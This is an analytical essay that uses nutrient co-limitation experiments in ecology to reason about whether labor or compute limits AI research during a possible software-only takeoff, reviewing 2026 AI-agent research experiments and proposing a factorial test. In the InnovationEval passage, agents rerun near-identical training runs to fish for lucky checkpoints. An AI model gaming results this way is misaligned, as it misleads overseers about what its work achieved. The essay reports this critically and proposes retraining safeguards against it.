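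In a software-only takeoff, the laboratory can't buy more chips, but it can still choose how many of its chips run AI workers and how many run experiments. If AI does all the labor, the same reasoning applies with chips in place of dollars, and the best division allocates chips in proportion to the two elasticities. With equal elasticities, half the chips should run AI workers. If the best division gave workers 5% of the chips and experiments 95%, the elasticity of labor would be only 0.05. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 5% is an assumption about a laboratory that also uses its chips for other things, so it doesn't show that labor would matter so little. But anyone who expects AI workers to get a small share of the chips, and also expects a large benefit from adding more workers, should explain why the laboratory wouldn't move more chips to them.

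Farrior and colleagues tested the hypothesis on real plants and found only moderate support for it. They sowed 36 plots in Minnesota with 32 grassland species, and from 2007 to 2010 gave them one of three levels of nitrogen and either natural rainfall or roughly twice as much water. Extra nitrogen increased the mass of leaves and extra water increased the mass of fine roots, which contradicts the idea that one resource limits everything. The results also contradict the multiple limitation hypothesis, which predicts that plants with more water will invest less in roots. In plots without added nitrogen, watering increased fine roots by 272 grams per square meter.

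One explanation for why several resources limit plant growth is that the limiting resource changes during the season. Water limits growth in dry spells, and light and nitrogen limit it after rain. Watering shortens the dry spells, so plants spend more of the season short of nitrogen. Roots collect both water and nitrogen, and plants grow more roots than would be best for the plot as a whole because otherwise their neighbors would take both first. AI companies might similarly buy chips or hire researchers partly to keep them from rivals. If so, the companies' spending would be a poor guide to what each input adds to research.

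### Mixtures

The grassland that Farrior and colleagues studied responds to several resources over a season, even if only one limits it at any moment. The same can happen when different inputs limit different parts of a system. Suppose a shortage of chips is holding up half of a laboratory's projects and a shortage of people is holding up the other half. Each project follows the law of the minimum, but more of either input would speed up the laboratory as a whole.

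If a laboratory with such a mixture of projects gives every project 1% more people, output rises by 1% in the projects that are short of people and stays the same in the others. The elasticity of output with respect to labor is therefore the share of total output that comes from projects short of people. As labor grows, more of these projects use up their spare chips and become limited by chips instead, so the elasticity falls. It falls abruptly if there are only two kinds of project, but gradually if there are hundreds of projects with different numbers of spare chips. Total output then rises along a smooth curve, even though each project's curve has a sharp corner.

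Peter Berck and Gloria Helfand made this argument about crop fields in 1990, to try to settle a dispute between agronomists who favored Liebig's law and economists who favored smooth functions. Both sides could be right because soil and water vary across a field. Each plant may have a single limiting input while the yield of the whole field responds smoothly to several.

Ecological communities can adjust more than a single species, whose needs are fairly fixed, because competition changes which species are present. *Does Liebig's law of the minimum scale up from species to communities?* (Danger, Daufresne and colleagues, 2008) examined this with a theoretical model and with bacteria in small artificial ecosystems. Species that need little of the scarce nutrient become more common, and the community's overall needs shift toward what the environment supplies, which leaves it limited by several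 nutrients at once. How far this goes depends on how diverse the species are. Danger and colleagues therefore doubt that ecologists should apply Liebig's law to communities, even where it works for each species. A company makes a similar adjustment when it responds to a chip shortage by replacing compute-hungry projects with ones that mostly need programmers.

Mixture probably explains much of the co-limitation that ecologists see in nature. *Temperature‐dependent responses to light and nutrients in phytoplankton* describes communities as typically limited by several resources, and attributes this to the differing needs of species and genotypes. But mixture is unlikely to explain every case. Held, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Nutrient colimitation is a quantitative, dynamic property of microbial populations*, found co-limitation under common laboratory conditions in clonal populations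 of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which contain no mixture of species. Even clones can differ in what they have stored, so this doesn't prove that two nutrients limit any individual cell at once.

AI laboratories contain a mixture of projects limited by labor and projects limited by compute. Forethought's interviewees said that coding mainly limits small experiments, while compute limits large ones. But such a mixture suggests waste. Suppose one project has enough people for one unit of output and enough chips for two, and another has enough people for two and enough chips for one. Together they produce two units. If they pooled their people and chips, they could produce three, a gain of 50% without buying anything. A laboratory that could move people and chips freely would keep reallocating them until no project had a surplus, and adding only one input would then do nothing. The mixture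 lasts only to the extent that people have specialized skills, managers have promised chips to particular teams, or managers don't know where the surpluses are.

The elasticities alone aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is correct. Three laboratories could each have an elasticity of 0.5 for both labor and compute, but different production functions. The first is Cobb-Douglas, the second is CES with σ = 0.5, and the third is an even mixture of labor-limited and compute-limited projects, each with twice as much of its plentiful input as it can use. Adding 1% more labor speeds up research by about 0.5% in all three, but multiplying labor by 100 speeds it up by a factor of 10 in the first, 1.98 in the second and 1.5 in the third.

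### Smooth responses in the four-arm test

A four-arm experiment with doubled inputs would give these laboratories different labels, some of which would not make sense. The table applies Harpole and colleagues' 38.5% cutoff to several production rules, again with a starting output of 1. In the mixtures, half the projects lack people and half lack chips.

| Production rule | Labor doubled | Compute doubled | Both doubled | Index | Result |
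|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the minimum, inputs balanced | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Simultaneous co-limitation |
| CES, equal weights, σ = 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2 | 0.33 | Neither input passes alone |
| Cobb-Douglas, labor 0.5, compute 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.17 | Independent co-limitation |
| Cobb-Douglas, labor 0.55, compute 0.45 | 1.46 | 1.37 | 2 | 0.17 | Single limitation by labor |
| Mixture, twice the plentiful input needed | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | Independent co-limitation |
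| Mixture, 1.5 times the plentiful input needed | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.5 | Simultaneous co-limitation |

The two Cobb-Douglas laboratories are nearly identical, but compute passes the cutoff in one and just misses it in the other. An experimenter would therefore report that both inputs limit the first laboratory and only labor limits the second. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, doubling an input raises output by at least 38.5% only if its exponent is at least 0.47. If the two exponents add up to 1, both inputs can pass only when each exponent is between 0.47 and 0.53. Multiplying an input by ten instead of doubling it widens this range to between 0.14 and 0.86.

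The CES laboratory with σ = 0.5 is an even clearer case. Increasing either input alone raises output by a third, which is a noticeable gain but below the cutoff. Increasing both doubles output, so the result resembles simultaneous co-limitation. However, the interaction index of 0.33 also falls slightly short, so a strict experimenter might hesitate to use even that label.

These problems largely disappear if the experimenter reports how large the responses are. The base-2 logarithm of the response to a doubling is the average output elasticity over that doubling. This gives compute elasticities of 0.5 and 0.45 for the two Cobb-Douglas laboratories, which correctly reflects how similar they are. It gives 0.42 for the laboratory with σ = 0.5, a little below the starting value of 0.5 because each input matters less as it becomes more plentiful.

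Doubling labor a second time, from twice to four times its original level, can show how quickly the elasticity falls. Output rises by another 41% in the equal-share Cobb-Douglas laboratory but by only 20% in the one with σ = 0.5. In the mixture where projects have twice the chips they need, output doesn't rise at all, because the first doubling used up the spare chips in the projects that lacked people. A real experiment would need many repeats to measure such differences.

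Biologists already collect data that suit this approach. *Evolutionary implications of Liebig's law of the minimum* describes an experiment that grew *E. coli* at twelve combinations of nitrogen and magnesium and plotted population density against nitrogen. The paper took nitrogen to be limiting where the line rose and magnesium to be limiting where it was flat. The elasticity can also be calculated from the steepness of such a line. The equivalent result for an AI laboratory would be, for example, that 10% more labor speeds up research by 4% at the present number of chips per researcher, together with the same measurement at several other ratios of chips to researchers.

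## What nutrient-addition experiments found

Ecologists have run more than a thousand experiments with nitrogen and phosphorus in lakes, seas, forests and grasslands. On average, plants and algae grow much more when they get both nutrients than when they get only one. Results that clearly contradict the law of the minimum are less common, and how common they are depends on how researchers designed the experiments and classified the results.

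### Experiments with nitrogen and phosphorus

Ecologists long thought that nitrogen was the main limit on growth on land and in the sea, and phosphorus the main limit in lakes. To test this, *Global analysis of nitrogen and phosphorus limitation of primary producers in freshwater* (Elser, Bracken and colleagues, 2007) combined 653 freshwater, 243 marine and 173 land experiments. It left out experiments that tested only one of the two nutrients, because researchers tend to test the one they already suspect is limiting.

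Each nutrient alone increased growth on land, in fresh water and in the sea. The two had about equal effects on land and in fresh water, while nitrogen had the larger effect in the sea. In all three environments, adding both increased growth more than adding either one. Elser and colleagues think the most likely reason is that adding one nutrient quickly makes the other scarce, which would mean that natural supplies of the two are fairly closely balanced.

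These averages don't show that any particular lake is co-limited. Suppose nitrogen alone doubles growth in half of all lakes, and phosphorus alone doubles it in the other half. Each nutrient would then raise average growth by 50%, and both together would raise it by 100%, even though every lake has a single limiting nutrient.

Harpole and colleagues avoided this problem by classifying experiments one at a time. Of the experiments that Elser and colleagues had collected, 641 had all four arms. The table gives the results at the 38.5% cutoff.

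| Result | Experiments | Share | Compatible with the law of the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial limitation | 141 | 22% | Yes |
| No response | 131 | 20% | Yes, if something else limits growth |
| Simultaneous co-limitation | 114 | 18% | Yes, if the two nutrients are balanced |
| Single limitation | 95 | 15% | Yes |
| Negative response | 95 | 15% | No |
| Independent co-limitation | 65 | 10% | No |

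About 65% of the experiments showed limitation by nitrogen or phosphorus, and 54% showed synergy, where adding both nutrients had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Only 28% met the strict definition of co-limitation, which covers the simultaneous and independent types.

Harpole and colleagues conclude that at least one in four experiments contradicts the law of the minimum. They base this on the 28% that showed strict co-limitation, but some of those showed the simultaneous type, which the law allows. Only the other strict type, independent co-limitation, clearly contradicts the law, and it accounts for 10% of all the experiments, or 16% of those that showed limitation. However, some experiments in the simultaneous group probably belong in the independent one, because they counted a 30% response to a single nutrient as no response.

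Surprisingly, in 73 of these 95 experiments, at least one treatment grew less than the control, which also contradicts the law of the minimum. In 59 of those 73, adding one nutrient reduced growth but adding the other as well reversed the loss, which suggests an imbalance between the two rather than poisoning. Similarly, adding AI workers could slow a laboratory's research if they took chips away from experiments.

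Harpole and colleagues also found that co-limitation was more common where the total nitrogen and phosphorus already present were low. But the ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus did not predict the type of limitation in the 115 experiments with suitable data, possibly because the totals include nutrients in forms that plants can't use. An AI laboratory's ratio of total chips to researchers could mislead in the same way, because many of the chips may be used to serve customers.

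All these shares come from published experiments, most of them in fresh water, and researchers did not choose the sites at random, so the shares do not estimate how much of the world's land or water is co-limited.

### Adding a third nutrient

A nutrient that nobody added may explain why some experiments found no response, and perhaps why some others found single limitation. The Nutrient Network, a group of ecologists who run the same fertilizer experiment at many sites, therefore tests three additions: nitrogen, phosphorus, and potassium with micronutrients. *Interactions among nutrients govern the global grassland biomass–precipitation relationship* (Fay, Gherardi and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 71 grasslands on six continents. Researchers at each site applied all eight combinations to 5-by-5-meter plots, with at least three plots per combination, for 4 to 14 years.

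Adding nitrogen alone increased aboveground plant mass by 23%, phosphorus alone by 6%, and both together by 43%. The combined gain would have been 29% if the separate effects added up and 30% if they multiplied, so the two nutrients reinforced each other. Potassium and micronutrients made no difference on average, though they did at a few sites.

Fay and colleagues found no limitation by nitrogen or phosphorus at 15 sites, limitation by one of them at 16, additive co-limitation at 21 and synergistic co-limitation at 15. About half the grasslands were therefore co-limited. That share isn't comparable with the 28% in the earlier analysis, because Fay and colleagues count a site as synergistically co-limited even if only one of the nutrients has an effect when added alone, which Harpole and colleagues would call serial limitation.

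The effect of fertilizer also varied with rainfall. Plants grew more at wetter sites even without fertilizer, and this increase with rainfall was 19% steeper with one added nutrient, 33% steeper with two and 51% steeper with all three. Researchers did not control rainfall, so other differences between wet and dry sites could contribute. Still, the response to two inputs can depend on a third that researchers don't vary. In AI research, the supply of good training data might be such an input.

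The most dramatic results come from the ocean. *Nutrient co-limitation in the ocean* describes eleven experiments that researchers ran on a cruise through the southeast Atlantic in December 2015, near the edge of a gyre, a huge rotating current whose center is poor in nutrients. The researchers filled one-liter bottles with seawater, added nitrogen, iron and cobalt in every combination, and kept the bottles in ocean-like light and temperature for two days. They then measured chlorophyll, the green pigment that indicates how much algae the water contains.

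Browning, Achterberg and colleagues report in *Nutrient co-limitation at the boundary of an oceanic gyre* that at four sites, chlorophyll increased only when the bottles got both nitrogen and iron. At three of these, it reached 21 to 38 times the level in untreated bottles. Three other sites showed serial limitation, meaning that one nutrient increased chlorophyll by itself and adding a second increased it further. At two more sites, near the coast where nutrients were plentiful, nitrogen alone was enough. At three of the four co-limited sites, chlorophyll increased by up to another two or three times when the bottles got cobalt, or vitamin B12, which contains cobalt, in addition to nitrogen and iron.

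Even such a large synergy is compatible with the law of the minimum, as long as nitrogen and iron are about equally scarce. Browning and colleagues reproduced the growth in their bottles with a simple model, whether it used the law of the minimum or multiplied the effects of the nutrients. A thirtyfold response to adding both inputs shows that both are scarce, but not how well one can replace the other.

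To estimate how common co-limitation is, Browning and colleagues looked for water with the same ratios of nitrogen to iron as their co-limited sites. In a global ocean model, about 2% of the surface ocean was in that range, and another 12% was in the range where they had found serial limitation. Measurements suggested that co-limitation might be about four times as common as the model implied. Browning and Moore's later global analysis of ocean experiments also found that co-limitation was common.

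### Cutoffs and statistical power

Harpole and colleagues' labels changed with the cutoff, but the combined share of independent and simultaneous co-limitation was steadier. It fell from about 40% to 25% of experiments as the cutoff rose from 5% to more than 200%. Their data are therefore better evidence that strict co-limitation is fairly common than that either type is more common than the other.

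The problem remains if a significance test is used instead of a cutoff. Many of these experiments have only three plots or bottles per treatment. Suppose the standard deviation between similar plots is 25% of their mean growth. In a standard comparison of three treated plots with three controls, the measured difference must be at least about 57% to be statistically significant. With twelve plots in each group, about 21% is enough.

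Suppose that nitrogen and phosphorus each increase growth by 40% and together double it. This is independent co-limitation. With only three plots per treatment, however, a researcher will often find that only the combined response is statistically significant and misclassify the result as simultaneous co-limitation. An AI experiment with a few teams per arm would have the same bias. Adding labor or compute alone could appear to have no effect even when each speeds up research by a worthwhile amount.

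### Dose

The Nutrient Network adds 10 grams of each main nutrient per square meter every year, an amount chosen because it should exceed what plants need. This is roughly 7 to 25 times the average amount that reaches land from the air. Researchers can use a dose this large to detect whether a nutrient matters at all, but they learn little from it about the effect of a small increase.

A large dose of one nutrient can also create a shortage of another, which the experiment then detects. *Aggravated phosphorus limitation on biomass production under increasing nitrogen loading* (2016), which combines results from many land experiments, concludes that phosphorus limits growth more strongly as nitrogen inputs rise. A plot that seems to need both nutrients after a heavy dose of nitrogen may therefore have needed only nitrogen before.

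The Minnesota experiment by Farrior and colleagues shows why it is useful to test several doses. In plots without added nitrogen, watering added 272 grams of fine roots per square meter, as mentioned earlier. In plots that got 7 grams of nitrogen fertilizer per square meter a year, it added 239 grams. At 14 grams, watered plots had 84 grams less than unwatered plots, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers would have concluded that water doesn't affect roots if they had tested only the highest nitrogen level, and would have missed how much the effect of water depends on nitrogen if they had tested only the lowest.

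### Duration

How long an experiment should run depends on how fast the organisms grow. In the collection by Elser and colleagues, experiments lasted on average about 7 days for floating algae, 1,900 days in grasslands and 2,200 days in tundra. Within each environment, longer experiments generally did not show clearly larger or smaller responses.

Harpole and colleagues found that independent co-limitation and negative responses were more common in longer experiments. They suggest that over time other resources become limiting and different species take over. Fertilizing a hayfield with nitrogen increased growth at first, but the effect disappeared over 17 years, possibly because the plants ran short of potassium. In one tundra experiment, the response to nitrogen and phosphorus grew over 15 years as different species became dominant. The short experiments were mostly on algae and the long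 ones mostly on land plants, so duration may not be the whole explanation. But the mix of results was similar in fresh water, in the sea and on land, which makes this less of a concern.

A long experiment can also change the system it is testing. Across 45 grasslands, Harpole (2016) found that plant diversity fell further when plots received more of the nutrients that limited them, even at sites where fertilizer didn't increase growth. After several years, the researchers are measuring a different community from the one they started with. The result is still useful as a measure of the long-run response.

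Wilcots, Schroeder and colleagues followed one grassland for 13 years in *Alleviation of nutrient co-limitation increases grassland biomass production, but not carbon storage* (2025). Adding nitrogen alone increased plant mass, and adding it with phosphorus, or with potassium and micronutrients, increased plant mass more. They call this pattern "serial co-limitation", which Harpole and colleagues call serial limitation. Their results also suggest that co-limitation can shift over time.

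### What researchers measure and which species are present

Wilcots and colleagues would have reached different conclusions if they had measured something other than plant mass, which showed serial limitation. In the same field at the same time, the balance between broad groups of plants showed simultaneous co-limitation, changing only when plots received all the nutrients. Nitrogen had no direct effect on soil organic matter, either alone or with the other nutrients.

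Farrior and colleagues' plots are another example, since nitrogen increased growth above ground and water increased it below. An ecologist who measured only leaves and stems would have concluded that nitrogen limits the grassland, and one who measured only roots would have concluded that water does. Even in the ocean experiments, iron alone improved the condition of the algae at one of the four co-limited sites without increasing the amount of chlorophyll.

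The result also depends on which species are present. The 2024 algae experiment used three communities, each made up of a different subset of seven species. In water with 35 times as much nitrogen as phosphorus, one community grew only when it got both nutrients, while the other two needed only more nitrogen. Similarly, two laboratories with the same number of chips per researcher could have different bottlenecks if they work on different kinds of problems.

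This experiment also tested whether co-limitation in a community comes from a mixture of species that lack different nutrients. *What drives growth responses of nitrogen and phosphorus (co-)limited primary producer communities?* reports signs of such a mixture in only one of the nine combinations of community and water. In most of the others, one dominant species, or two similar ones, determined the result. But a few species soon crowded out the rest in these flasks, so the result is weak evidence against mixtures in a diverse lake, or in a company with hundreds of projects.

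### Lessons for a test with labor and compute

These experiments show what an experimenter needs to get right when testing any two inputs. They are not evidence about how often AI research is co-limited, because the percentages found for algae and grass need not apply to AI laboratories.

Researchers in the Atlantic found that adding nitrogen and iron together can raise chlorophyll to as much as 38 times the level in untreated bottles. They would have missed this if no bottles had received both nutrients, so experiments should test inputs together as well as separately.

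Varying the amounts of labor and compute also helps. Three levels of each give nine combinations, so an experimenter with 36 teams can assign four to each, compared with nine teams per arm in the simplest design. The smaller groups reduce precision less than they might seem to, because the experimenter can fit one curve to the results from all 36 teams. The levels should include small increases, which matter for a laboratory's next budget, and very large ones, which matter for a software-only takeoff.

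The test has to run long enough for the teams to adjust. A team that gets ten times the compute may spend its first week running its existing plan faster. Only later will it try experiments that needed more compute than it used to have, and a one-week test would miss their value. After a year, the team may have hired different people or changed its research agenda, much as fertilized grasslands end up with different species. Short and long tests can therefore give different results and both be correct.

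The experimenter should also choose which outcome to measure before starting, and preferably measure more than one. Extra chips could increase the number of completed experiments without increasing the number of improvements the laboratory adopts. Better AI is what matters for the takeoff argument, and completed experiments are only a step toward it.

Finally, the results should include the size and uncertainty of each response, so that readers can apply a different cutoff or none at all. An AI experiment could be more informative than most nutrient experiments in one respect. Fay and colleagues found that nitrogen increased plant mass by 23%, but the soil already held an unknown amount of usable nitrogen before they added fertilizer. Without the percentage increase in the input, they can't calculate an output elasticity. A laboratory can count the researcher hours and chip hours that each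 team had at the start, so it could calculate the elasticities of both labor and compute.

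## Controlled experiments on AI research tasks

Experimenters can give an AI agent the same research problem many times, each time from the same starting point, which is impossible with human researchers. This makes it feasible to vary labor and compute in research much as a nutrient experiment varies nutrients. Four experiments from 2026 come close to doing this. All four varied labor, mostly by changing which AI model did the work, but only one also varied the chips, and only for a single agent.

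In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared how well AI models and human experts design experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents can discover a new training method. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write complete research papers in a setup called ResearchArena. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which people worked with either an older or a newer model.

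| Experiment | What varied | What stayed fixed | Missing arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Who designed the experiments: an AI model or a human expert | 40 hours on one chip; the agent that wrote the code | More compute; more of both |
| Owen and Bye | The AI model and, in follow-up runs, whether it knew the human method | The task; 3,000 chip-hours in each of the two main runs | More compute; more of both |
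| Zhang and colleagues | The agent and, for one agent, the chips | The research topics | More chips for the other two agents |
| METR | The AI model that helped a person | The task; eight hours of human work | More compute; more of both |

### Better researchers with the same chips

Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two roles. The Researcher describes an experiment in words, and the Coder writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (an Nvidia chip widely used for AI) and reports the result. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, so only the Researcher changed. Twenty AI models and 24 human experts took the Researcher role, with at least two experts for each of the eight tasks. The tasks included selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and a score on hidden test data measured success. A run ended after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours of elapsed time.

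The main result is a "compute multiplier". If the best expert on a task needs 40 chip-hours to reach some score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Better judgment about which experiments to run can therefore replace a lot of compute, at least on tasks like these.

Although Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as fast, its final scores were only 14% higher than the best experts', measured from a deliberately weak starting solution. If we treat these averages as a single run, Opus 5.5 matched the experts after about 17 chip-hours and gained only another 14% in the remaining 23. Improvement gets harder on each task as the score rises, so a large gain in speed can produce only a small gain in the final score.

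It also matters whether labor gets better or merely faster. The median AI run took 48 hours, and the chip was busy for about 40 of them. If the agents had thought and coded instantly, the same experiments would still have taken about 40 hours, a speedup of at most 1.2 times. A chip ten times as fast could have cut the run to about 12 hours, a speedup of four times. Without a faster chip, the agents could have saved much time only by choosing better experiments.

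Jaffe and Sherburn also varied how much one model thought, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing several amounts of labor. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. They then required it to produce 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of thought and output before it could sit idle during an experiment. This raised the multiplier by about another 38%, but the interval runs from a 14% decrease to a 118% increase, so there may have been no effect. When it thought more, the model often wrote down a predicted result in advance and listed the conditions under which it would cancel an experiment.

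Prediction is one way for labor to replace compute, because a researcher who already knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the score won't change and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

METR randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment strengthens this comparison because people who choose the newest model may also be better programmers. But the result measures hours of human work, so a project that spends most of its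 time waiting for chips would speed up by less.

All this evidence comes from small, well-defined problems. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They also examined 540 of the models' final solutions and found none with a truly new component. The human solutions were also mostly combinations of known methods.

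The experts also had far less compute than researchers at a leading laboratory. They worked a median of 67 hours with about $100 of chip time, or roughly $3,000 over a working year at that rate. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost more than $10 million per member of its research staff. A result obtained with thousands of times less compute per person may not hold at OpenAI, even if the tasks resemble the work done there.

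### More chips for the same agent

ResearchArena is the only one of the four studies that gave an agent more chips. Three agents, Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics. AI reviewers with access to the code and logs scored the papers out of 10. Zhang and colleagues then had Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, repeat the eight topics that needed graphics chips, using H100s instead of a single A6000, a less powerful workstation chip. The average score fell from 4.50 to 4.26, and they concluded that compute was not the bottleneck.

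The result is weak evidence even about Codex. The score for one topic, datasets and benchmarks, fell by a full point, and without that topic the average change is less than 0.1. The size of the compute increase is also unclear, because Zhang and colleagues describe the new hardware as eight H100s in one passage and as one in another. The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. The most lenient gave scores that averaged 2.8 points higher than the strictest reviewer's.

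If the result is right anyway, more compute alone did not help Codex. That rules out independent co-limitation but leaves three possibilities open. Labor might be the only limiting input, compute might become limiting once the agent improves, or the two might be simultaneously co-limiting, in which case a better agent would also need more chips before its papers improved. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to test a better agent on both kinds of hardware. They ran two other agents on the same eight topics, but only on the A6000, not the H100s. Claude Code matched Codex's score of 4.50, and Kimi Code scored 3.19.

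Codex seems to have made little use of its chips. It planned fewer than six experiments per paper on average, and human inspectors judged 42% of its papers on these topics to have too little experimental evidence. Codex could have used more chips to produce that evidence, but only if it had planned the experiments. In the tests by Jaffe and Sherburn, GPT-5.4 had a compute multiplier of 0.21, compared with 1.60 for GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model. Giving more chips to a weak researcher may not show how much they would help a strong one.

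Newer models seem to benefit more from long runs. After the first 30 chip-hours, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs improved their test score further, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. This suggests that extra compute is more valuable when the labor is better, as it would be if compute and labor were complements.

Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated their results as if every run had stopped early, and Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for any cutoff from 10 to 40 chip-hours. This doesn't make up for the missing compute arm, because stopping a run early reduces both labor (the agent's thinking) and compute. The ratio between them hardly changes, so the comparison can't show how well one replaces the other. The agents also planned for 40 hours, and an agent that knew it had only 10 might have chosen different experiments.

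The agents in InnovationEval did poorly even though each had 75 times the compute budget used in Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment. Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 chip-hours each and asked for a new technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The method came from a recent human-written paper that neither agent had seen.

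On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it also slowed training down, and at similar training times it achieved only 15%. Fable 5's technique produced no gain. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 said it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". An agent that uses its compute this way probably still has compute left but no good ideas to test.

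Carrying out a known idea well was evidently a limiting form of labor, as was coming up with new ideas. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training, but both fell short of its result. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the full text.

These results don't show that compute was unimportant. InnovationEval had no runs at 300 or 30,000 chip-hours, so we can't tell whether the agents would have done just as badly with a tenth of the compute, or noticeably better with ten times as much. The human paper doesn't answer this either, because the people who wrote it didn't work under the same budget. InnovationEval also used only one task, and the agents might do better on a different kind of discovery.

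### Turning labor into saved compute

Engineering labor can also substitute for additional chips by making code more efficient, so that the same training run needs less compute. Anthropic has a recurring test in which its models try to make training code run faster. The speed-up was about 3-fold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026.

This test again varies labor, by changing the model while keeping the starting code the same, so it doesn't show how much the saved compute would speed up research. It also doesn't show that training at Anthropic became 17 times more efficient in those eleven months, because each new model starts from the original slow code and the test measures how much inefficiency it can find there.

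A leading laboratory's main training code has much less waste, because skilled engineers have already spent years removing it. The chip's peak computing speed also limits further gains. If a program already uses 40% of that speed, engineers can make it at most 2.5 times as fast without changing the calculation. Going further requires a different calculation, such as a better training algorithm, and the laboratory then has to run experiments to check that the new algorithm learns as well as the old one.

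Code for new experiments is a more promising target, since researchers often write it in a hurry and use it only a few times. Suppose a tenth of a laboratory's experiment compute runs such code, which AI could make 52 times as fast, and the rest runs mature code, which AI could make 1.2 times as fast. The laboratory could then run about 1.33 times as many experiments, compared with about 1.11 times if AI sped up only the new code and 1.18 times if it sped up only the mature code. Further gains would have to come almost entirely from the mature code, because even an infinite speed-up of the new code would barely raise the total.

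### Randomized compute budgets

Researchers who study the takeoff argument have proposed measuring how much compute matters more directly, by randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much each group discovers. Managers normally give the most chips to the most promising projects, so without random assignment, teams with more chips would succeed more often partly because their projects were more promising to begin with.

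An experiment that randomizes only compute budgets would measure the output elasticity of compute at the current level of labor. With several budget sizes, it would also show how quickly the benefit of more compute fades. Predicting what happens when labor multiplies, as it would in a takeoff, would still require assuming a formula such as the CES function and extrapolating, which is a good reason to randomize labor as well.

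Another proposed experiment would test whether improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones. If they usually do, the argument that compute limits AI research progress is much weaker. But a test at the largest scale requires about as much compute as training a leading model, which few organizations can afford.

Another proposal is to measure how much software progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms. An experimenter could train models using each of the four combinations of old or new data and old or new algorithms. If much of the progress comes from data, and the best data comes from sources that AI labor can't multiply, such as human experts, a software-only takeoff is less likely.

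### A factorial design for AI research

A full experiment could use teams of 1, 4 or 16 copies of the same AI agent and give each team 1, 4 or 16 chips for experiments. These nine combinations would include the original four arms. Every team would start from the same code and try to reduce the compute needed to train a small model to a given quality. The experiment would measure how long each team takes to halve that compute, so a team that takes half as long has twice the pace.

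Each task should be run in all nine combinations, because differences between tasks caused most of the uncertainty in Jaffe and Sherburn's results, and comparing teams on the same task removes much of it. With eight tasks and six runs of each task per combination, the experiment needs 432 runs. At the costs that Jaffe and Sherburn report for Opus 5.5, and with up to 40 hours of use per chip, the runs would cost about $850,000, including roughly $300,000 for the experiment chips.

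A team can rerun a useless method until it gets a lucky result, as the agents did in InnovationEval. A team with 16 chips can do more reruns than a team with one, which would make compute look more valuable than it is. To prevent this, the experimenter should retrain each team's chosen solution several times, on separate chips, and count only the average result.

The table gives the pace each hypothesis predicts, relative to a team with one agent and one chip. It assumes that multiplying both inputs by 16 makes research 16 times as fast. The CES and Cobb-Douglas rows give labor and compute equal weight.

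| Hypothesis | 4× labor | 16× labor | 16× compute | 16× both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the minimum, chips scarce, twice the labor needed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Law of the minimum, labor scarce, twice the chips needed | 2 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| Law of the minimum, inputs balanced | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 16 |
| Cobb-Douglas, σ = 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| CES, σ = 2 | 2.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 16 |

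In practice, the last column will probably be lower than 16, because agents working in parallel duplicate one another's work and some steps have to happen in sequence. The arm with more of both inputs is important because it helps distinguish these losses from a shortage of chips. Suppose 16 times the labor makes research 1.88 times as fast. This could be because chips are scarce and σ is 0.5, or because larger teams waste a lot of effort and σ is 1. The arm with both inputs would show a 16-fold speed-up in the first case and about a 3.5-fold speed-up in the second.

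The two explanations have different consequences for a takeoff. With σ = 0.5, raising labor to 256 times its original level would increase the pace only from 1.88 to 1.99, close to the ceiling of 2. With σ = 1 and wasteful teams, it would increase the pace to about 3.5, and adding more labor would continue to help. The intermediate dose, four times the labor, should give a pace of 1.6 in the first case and 1.37 in the second. That difference might be too small to detect with 432 runs, but the arm with both inputs should easily distinguish the two explanations.

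A takeoff would bring more capable agents as well as more copies, so the experimenter should repeat the design with an older and a newer model. The results above suggest that capability could matter more than the number of copies. Sixteen agents that can't identify a promising next step may all run versions of the same poor experiment.

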